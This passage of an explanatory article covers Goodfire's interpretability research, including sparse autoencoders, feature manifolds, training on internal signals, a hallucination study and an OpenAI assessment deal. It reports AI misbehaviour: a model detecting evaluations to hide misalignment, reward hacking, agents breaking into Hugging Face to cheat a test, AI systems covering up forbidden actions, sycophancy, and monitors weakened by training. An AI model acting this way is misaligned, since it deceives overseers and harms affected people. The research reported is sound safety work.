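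McGrath gave a similar example with layers. If a model spreads one feature over three layers, a description that says so is shorter than one that lists three features and adds that they are the same. By contrast, he expected ReLU, JumpReLU and batch top-K to score about the same, all else being equal. Much of the engineering that had improved SAEs on the usual measures would therefore make little difference to the score.

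But description length is hard to calculate, and researchers could not yet train an SAE to minimise it directly. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution it was "the ideal optimization target, if only we could optimize it". Short descriptions also aren't always understandable. For example, nobody can read a compressed computer file, even though it is a very short description of its contents.

### The proto-paradigm

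Labenz asked whether the field still lacked a paradigm, the set of shared assumptions that the historian Thomas Kuhn thought a mature science works within. McGrath said that people remember Kuhn for the revolutions, but that most science is normal science, which produces useful knowledge and also turns up the anomalies that later cause a revolution. He thought interpretability had a "proto-paradigm". The assumptions were in place among a fairly large group of researchers, but the whole field did not agree on them. He listed roughly these:

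- Neural networks contain things that people can understand.
- Features are directions in activation space, and the distance along a direction gives the feature's intensity.
- Superposition lets a model hold more features than it has dimensions.
- Features connect to form circuits.

He called this more or less the Anthropic paradigm, and his advice was to keep pushing it until the anomalies showed themselves.

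Cammarata's criticism of superposition, which came from inside Goodfire, is a candidate for one. In 2019 he and Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image network appeared to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now writes that no later part of the network reads that combination back out, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. If he is right, the field would have to give up one tenet, but the claim that networks contain understandable things would be stronger.

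McGrath saw no rival approach with a complete worldview. The nearest was parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, whereas SAEs split its activations. Lee Sharkey, whose group developed a leading version, had moved from Apollo to Goodfire. McGrath did not think researchers had to choose between the two approaches. A network is already a graph of causes and effects, with neurons as its nodes and weights as its edges, and interpretability researchers try to replace it with a much smaller graph that still describes the computation. The smaller graph obviously needs both nodes and edges, so in his view researchers need to study both activations and weights.

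This is a good reason to work on both, but the results may not fit together, because parameter decomposition might produce edges that do not connect the features an SAE finds. Balsam later predicted, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, that researchers would use a mixture of tools, with parameter decomposition for attention and something else for the residual stream. He said Goodfire had already combined parameter decomposition with targeted training to make a language model forget German and keep Dutch.

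### Rings, helices and manifolds

McGrath himself wanted to extend the tenet about directions. He asked Labenz to imagine data that lies on a ring around the origin, where a single number, the angle, specifies each point's position. An SAE has no feature for the angle. Its features are directions pointing outwards from the origin, so it places them around the ring and uses whichever is nearest to the point.

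If the ring has radius 1 and only one of n evenly spaced features fires at a time, the largest error is sin(π/n). Eight features leave an error of up to 0.38, 80 leave 0.039, and 800 leave 0.0039. Letting two neighbouring features fire together removes the error but makes the description less sparse. A researcher could keep using more computing power to get a longer list of features without learning that they formed a ring.

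Language models seem to arrange the days of the week like this. Balsam said that an SAE would find seven features, one per day, and that both descriptions make sense in this case. He was more worried about arithmetic. Anthropic's circuit tracing had made Claude seem to add using a set of overlapping rules of thumb. Claude may add that way, but other work had found transformers doing modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) with trigonometry. Balsam thought the rules of thumb might be an artefact of a tool that cannot show a continuous shape.

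In March 2026 McGrath developed this into an argument about circuits. He told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers explain how a model adds 17 and 54, separately explain how it adds 13 and 99, and hope that these accounts generalise. In his view, a real account of an addition circuit should hold for any two numbers. To produce one, researchers first have to map the space of possible inputs. In the model that space is a manifold, the field's loose word for a curve or surface along which related values lie, and the circuit turns one manifold into another at a later layer.

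His example was a helix of numbers. An SAE feature picks out one patch of the helix, firing strongly for 5, less for 4 and 6, and weakly for 3. He accepted that one can describe the days of the week as seven unrelated things. But he said we need to explain why they lie roughly in a plane, since the model could have scattered them anywhere.

Goodfire has since built tools on this idea. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution later in 2026 that a block-sparse featurizer keeps only a few features active, as an SAE does, but gives each one a short list of numbers (a block) instead of a single strength. One block of two numbers can then represent a ring. In an image model, the company found a block for a walking wolf, and the block's values changed as the wolf moved.

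The geometry may also explain why steering is unreliable. In Goodfire's early public demo, a little steering did nothing and a lot produced gibberish. Balsam thinks this is because pushing in a straight line takes the activations off the manifold, into regions they don't normally occupy. On a ring of seven days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday doesn't correspond to any day, because it is only 22% of the way out from the centre. Balsam said that following the curve works far better, and that Goodfire has used this method to control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped part of a protein.

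These are Goodfire's own results, but the protein example is a demanding test because anyone can check the answer by counting the blades. Balsam sees the new picture as a generalisation of the old one, because a simple weighted sum can still recover the features. This leaves most of McGrath's list intact but changes what a feature is.

### Timelines

In 2024 McGrath had talked about the science of interpretability in terms of "the next couple of decades". In May 2025 Labenz asked whether a data centre full of AI geniuses might arrive in two years. Balsam did not rule it out, but said such AIs might well choose to work on interpretability too. Because experiments in the physical world are slow, he said, they would want to train large models of biology or materials and then work out what those models had learned. McGrath concluded that Goodfire was doing all right either way, because interpretability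 is useful if AI advances slowly and is what those AIs will be working on if it advances fast.

That argument is reasonable for science but weaker for safety, where the tools have to be ready before the models that need checking. If AI systems soon do interpretability research better than people, work that takes people decades is also less valuable.

McGrath was not sure how far AI's progress would extend. He asked whether it was like the catch-up growth of a poorer country, which can grow fast by adopting what richer countries already do, and said it was hard to tell. Balsam thought progress had been fastest where people could give a clear training signal, and pointed out that nobody has an automatic way to check whether science is done well.

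AI now does some interpretability research. In 2026 Goodfire began selling Silico, an AI research agent it had first built for its own staff. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the $1,000 monthly subscription covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, with a person directing the work. In a one-day hackathon, Goodfire's staff used Silico to build biological-risk classifiers for protein models that were state of the art, if niche. But researchers can score a classifier automatically against labelled examples, which gives the agent the kind of signal that Balsam said most of science lacks. His point applies more to biology itself, where checking a result may require a slow experiment.

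### The case for less ambitious aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had used the measures McGrath hoped to improve, and lost faith in them. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith, Engels and colleagues explained why they had changed direction. They wrote that better reconstruction had taught them little. Perfect reconstruction would be fantastic but seemed highly unrealistic, they wrote, and they could not say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be.

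They learned more from tasks with a clear result. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They now recommend that researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem where success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe.

They held up work at Anthropic as an example to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at detecting that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This simple method didn't require a full account of the model or even a good SAE, and Nanda (2025) stressed in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it had worked better than more complex ones.

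Minimum description length does not answer this criticism, because it might rank two decompositions correctly and still leave researchers unable to say what either is good for. McGrath's best reply is probably that somebody found feature absorption by following up an oddity. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda, Smith and colleagues accept curiosity-driven research, provided that researchers regularly test it against a task, and they do not say that ambitious work should stop.

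Anthropic's change is more awkward for McGrath because he had described the proto-paradigm as Anthropic's. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that breaking models down completely had historically been the team's main focus. One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning has become less revealing. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

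An investigator can use a partial answer, such as evidence that a model represented an action as forbidden, long before anyone has a complete list of the model's features. Goodfire was selling such partial answers by 2025, so it is closer in practice to the two larger teams than McGrath's theory suggests. In March 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that people had begun asking what interpretability is for. By then, part of his answer was to use it during training.

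## The March 2026 interview: using interpretability during training

McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability is for scientific discovery, for monitoring and auditing, and for intentional design, which is Goodfire's name for using interpretability during training to influence what a model learns. He thought people already understood discovery and monitoring fairly well. Much of the March 2026 conversation was therefore about intentional design.

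McGrath explains the idea with an analogy from control engineering. An autopilot has instruments that show where the plane is heading and controls that change its course, so it can correct for each gust of wind as it arrives. Companies mostly train language models without such live feedback. They choose the data, run the training and test the result. If the model uses too many emojis, for example, they adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants interpretability to supply the instruments. In his February 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he compared the present method to steering a speeding bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror.

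Nobody could review every training example, so McGrath would give the job to a language model. It would compare what each example is about to teach with a written statement of how the finished model should behave, then decide what to allow.

### Pirate arithmetic

The essay's example is a model that trains on sums explained in pirate speech. It gets better at arithmetic, but it also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, McGrath starts from the gradient. After each example, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the model's error and computes how every internal number should change to make the error smaller. At any point in the residual stream this gives a direction, g, which researchers can compare with the directions of known SAE features. The score for a feature is

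score = average over tokens of a(g · d)

where d is the feature's direction and a is how strongly the feature is active on that token.

In an invented example, arithmetic and pirate speech have perpendicular directions of length 1, and g is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. If both features are active at strength 1, their scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so training on this token strengthens pirate speech slightly more than arithmetic. In Goodfire's real example, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

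McGrath calls this decomposition "somewhat hacky". One weakness is that the formula gives a score of zero to any feature that is off throughout the text, even if the gradient points towards switching it on.

With the scores in hand, the obvious move is to delete the unwanted part:

g′ = g − (g · d)d

Here d is the pirate direction, and only the 0.6 of arithmetic remains. McGrath said this works very poorly. He calls it fighting backprop, and said that "gradient descent will always win". The data still favour pirate speech, and the model has components that support it at many depths. Backpropagation runs from the output towards the input, so a deletion halfway through changes only the updates to earlier layers. The later layers still receive their full updates towards pirate speech.

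He contrasted it with inoculation prompting, a technique other researchers developed to deal with reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the way a task is scored. If the prompt forbids cheating but cheating still earns the reward, the model learns to cheat and, Balsam added, learns more broadly to ignore its instructions. With inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. Because the permission explains the cheating, the model is less likely to become a cheat in general.

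The same trick would apply to the pirate data. An instruction to talk like a pirate makes the pirate words easier to predict, so they cause less error. The part of the gradient that pushes the model toward pirate speech then shrinks, which leaves less to delete. But McGrath pointed out that a fixed prompt is still open-loop control. It helps only with a problem that somebody thought of in advance.

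Intentional design is supposed to combine this kind of control with live observation. The essay says there are algorithms that can keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate style, but it does not give one. Readers can therefore check how Goodfire measures what an example teaches, but not how it chooses which of those things the model learns. McGrath also concedes that ordinary methods could fix the pirate problem, such as training on pairs of pirate and plain solutions, but he claims his approach would have the advantage of working on each example without extra data.

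McGrath hopes that using interpretability during training will eventually save computing power too. A reward is a single number, whereas a written complaint from an expert contains far more information. If a model could learn from one example what now takes 100, a developer could use 100 times as much computing power on each example without increasing the total. For now, he said, some versions need substantially more computing power. He wants to start with the later stages of training, when a model's concepts have mostly formed. Most people already think that is hard and possibly doomed, he said, and he did not want to add the difficulties of the earlier stages.

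### The hallucination study

Goodfire's first public test dealt with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In the paper *Features as Rewards*, which McGrath co-authored, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a score for each output and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

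Scoring factual claims accurately is expensive because a capable model has to search the web to check them. The team estimated that 300 training steps with such checks would cost about $344,000. Instead, they paid for a smaller number of checks once and trained probes to reproduce the results. Gemma answered prompts from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled the claims in those answers. The team trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's activations, another to estimate whether a claim was false, and two more to grade corrections and retractions.

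When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. The reward for the response is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores legibility and relevance. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model in training. Because the reward terms are multiplied together, gibberish that scores well on the probe still gets a low reward. Rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800 this way. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper, gives roughly $2,500 for the full run of about 360 steps, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

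On 999 prompts held out from training, the complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the rest of it | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the claims they target | 13 |

The complete system runs the probes while the model answers and picks the best of 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim. Without these steps, the trained model hallucinates only 10% less than before training. The inserted corrections help because later claims no longer build on the error. McGrath suggested that they also show the model examples of itself checking its work. Most of this benefit does not depend on the training, since untrained Gemma with inserted corrections already gained 24.9 points this way. Training did improve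 the corrections, but the study is stronger evidence for live monitoring than for changing what a model learns.

When the team drew 256 candidate responses from untrained Gemma, using the probes to choose among them worked nearly 15 percentage points better than prompting Gemma to grade its own responses. So the activations held information that was missing from Gemma's own grades. McGrath's explanation is that models learn from text in which people make things up all the time. A model has to do the same to write fiction, so it can represent a claim as probably nonsense and still write it.

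The system caught only 56% of the false claims and dealt properly with 58% of those, or about a third of the total.

Labenz asked whether the model had got worse at anything else. McGrath reported essentially no degradation, with one benchmark up by a percent and another down. Scores on nine of the ten benchmarks changed by a point or less, but the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. That drop is probably not due to chance if the team ran all of the exam's roughly 14,000 questions, and a loss of knowledge would be a problem because the training was meant to improve accuracy. The tests may also not have been very sensitive, since the original model scored 23.3 under the team's set-up on a mathematics benchmark where its published score is 83.8.

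McGrath also said the model did not make fewer claims, which would have been an easy way to avoid errors. Prasad and colleagues counted 63.4 claims per answer from the trained model without inserted corrections, against 63.6 before training. With inserted corrections, the number fell to 59.1, about 7% lower. Some answers broke down after repeated corrections, and McGrath said the team had searched for the worst failures and put them at the front of a public viewer. Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this.

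### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability as an independent check on finished models and worry that training on internal signals will spoil it. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, calls Goodfire's plan an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", on the grounds that optimising against an interpretability method eventually degrades it. Research outside Goodfire has found that some forms of training on internal signals make monitors less reliable, while others leave them working.

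McGrath agreed that the crude version fails. He defended the hallucination study on the grounds that the probe ran on a frozen copy of the model and that training used only the probe's score, never a gradient through the probe. Gemini's web searches confirmed that false claims had become rarer. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. When the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before the probe failed. He called the result an update rather than a proof, and said he was not making a general claim.

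His evidence is good for hallucinations, because the team could check the probe against the facts. Nobody has an equivalent of web search for checking deception, and Balsam said he would not recommend using these methods to make a model less deceptive given current understanding. The evidence also doesn't carry over to the pirate scheme, where the interpretability tool would act directly on the model's training updates, so a frozen copy offers no protection. Participants in the LessWrong discussion noted this structural difference but didn't settle whether it makes the scheme safer.

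An internal signal can also be a bad reward simply because increasing it doesn't improve results. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a test of SAE features associated with success in a robot-control model. Researchers could select actions that scored much higher on those features, but the robot did not succeed more often.

In his essay, McGrath suggests keeping separate sets of interpretability tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, because they have to run constantly. A company tests a finished model only once before release, so it can use slower methods, including AI agents that investigate the model at length. He admits that this is hypothetical, and that tools that share an assumption about how models represent things may also share a weakness.

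Labenz then asked what McGrath would do if Anthropic called him in to use his best techniques on a real system. His first principle was "first, do no harm". Anthropic planned to use interpretability as its test, and he did not want to disrupt that. He would not use intentional design on a frontier model yet. He would first want serious auditing games, in which investigators try to find a model's hidden faults. The investigators would have to do at least as well on models trained with his methods as on other models, unless there were no faults left to find. This condition is sensible and much stricter than anything the hallucination study tested. He thought the science could get there "quite fast".

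### What Goodfire holds back

McGrath gave Labenz two reasons for not publishing everything. One was commercial. The other was that promising research may turn out to be dangerous, and a company that has published everything except the final step has no "line of retreat". He joked that he had given the commercial reason first to avoid an eye roll from the audience. He also said the secrecy was greater "than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist".

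McGrath deserves credit for acknowledging the financial motive. But either reason would lead Goodfire to stay silent, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes. Secrecy also creates a safety risk, because other companies may try the same idea without knowing how it fails. Labenz made this point with an OpenAI paper whose main contribution was showing that one training method causes a serious problem. A failed method has little commercial value, so Goodfire's willingness to publish its failures would be a fair test of which reason matters more.

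Balsam said that Goodfire's deals start at seven figures and that, over time, he wants customers to specify how a model should behave and receive one that does. He argued that because the company also sells monitoring, it would damage its own product if its training methods made models harder to monitor. He also said that Goodfire would not keep a solution to alignment to itself for profit.

### Sycophancy, memorisation and new designs

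Labenz asked whether Goodfire could fix sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, by training away its ability to represent what other people think. McGrath said this would ruin the model, which needs that ability to work out what users want. He said training should instead target the part of the circuit where the ability feeds into flattery. This is hard to do because, according to his essay, the field is only beginning to understand circuits.

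Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability*, which Ho wrote in July 2025, gave an earlier example of the problem. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was "off" about a sycophantic version of ChatGPT before its release, and Ho argued that better tools might have let them find the cause. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 reported that Goodfire had used Ai2's openly published training materials to trace a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire had also predicted how preference training (training on examples of better and worse answers) would change the model, and had tested targeted fixes. A developer who knows which examples cause a behaviour can also repair the data, without changing the gradient.

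McGrath was fond of another Goodfire project, which tried to separate the weights a model uses for memorised text from those it uses for reasoning. The method measures curvature, meaning how sharply the model's error rises when its weights shift slightly in a particular direction, and averages this over many examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised passage and zero on 999 other texts, giving an average of 0.1. A direction that all 1,000 texts use, with a curvature of 1 on each, averages 1. Removing the directions with low averages therefore removed much of the memorisation, and performance on some reasoning tasks went up.

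McGrath pointed out that the method cannot tell the memorised passage from a direction with a curvature of 0.1 on every text, because both average 0.1. A measure of the spread could distinguish them. He thought the method might help fine-tuning keep general lessons and discard memorised ones, but nobody at Goodfire had really tried it. He expected changes to the training data to be more useful for building a small model that reasons without knowing many facts. For example, an article's facts could be placed before it, so that the model learns to reason from them instead of memorising them. He did not know whether such a model would be easier to interpret, or just "a giant thicket of logical entailments".

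When asked whether new designs might be more interpretable, McGrath said that people often forget to look. He cited work, which he thought came from the research group Transluce, showing that the neurons in ordinary transformers are often interpretable. "The sparse autoencoder was inside you all along," he said, seven months before Cammarata's essay. His other example was mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, or experts. With only 64 experts, each has to do several unrelated jobs, but the routes that tokens take through them seem to be interpretable. He speculated that models might improve partly by becoming more interpretable, a thought he called almost Panglossian.

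### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire later published a paper on monitoring, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), with McGrath as a senior author. It describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. The paper opens with the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to learn how to cheat on an evaluation.

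On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to analyse the models' internals. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are chiefly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

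Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought it looked a lot like contract work. METR, by contrast, will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the whole programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had said he would grant.

The arrangement does not break McGrath's rule about frontier models, because OpenAI's description covers watching and debugging a training run, not selecting parts of its gradient. But it does create a slower version of his feedback loop, in which people adjust the training. If OpenAI's researchers kept adjusting it until Goodfire's tools stopped detecting problems, the tools could become less reliable as a test. His proposal to train with some tools and test with others would help, and OpenAI has separate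 assessors who could do the testing.

The deal followed the talks about a sale. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that those talks also covered a possible partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly declined to sell to OpenAI, the company it is now assessing, because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.
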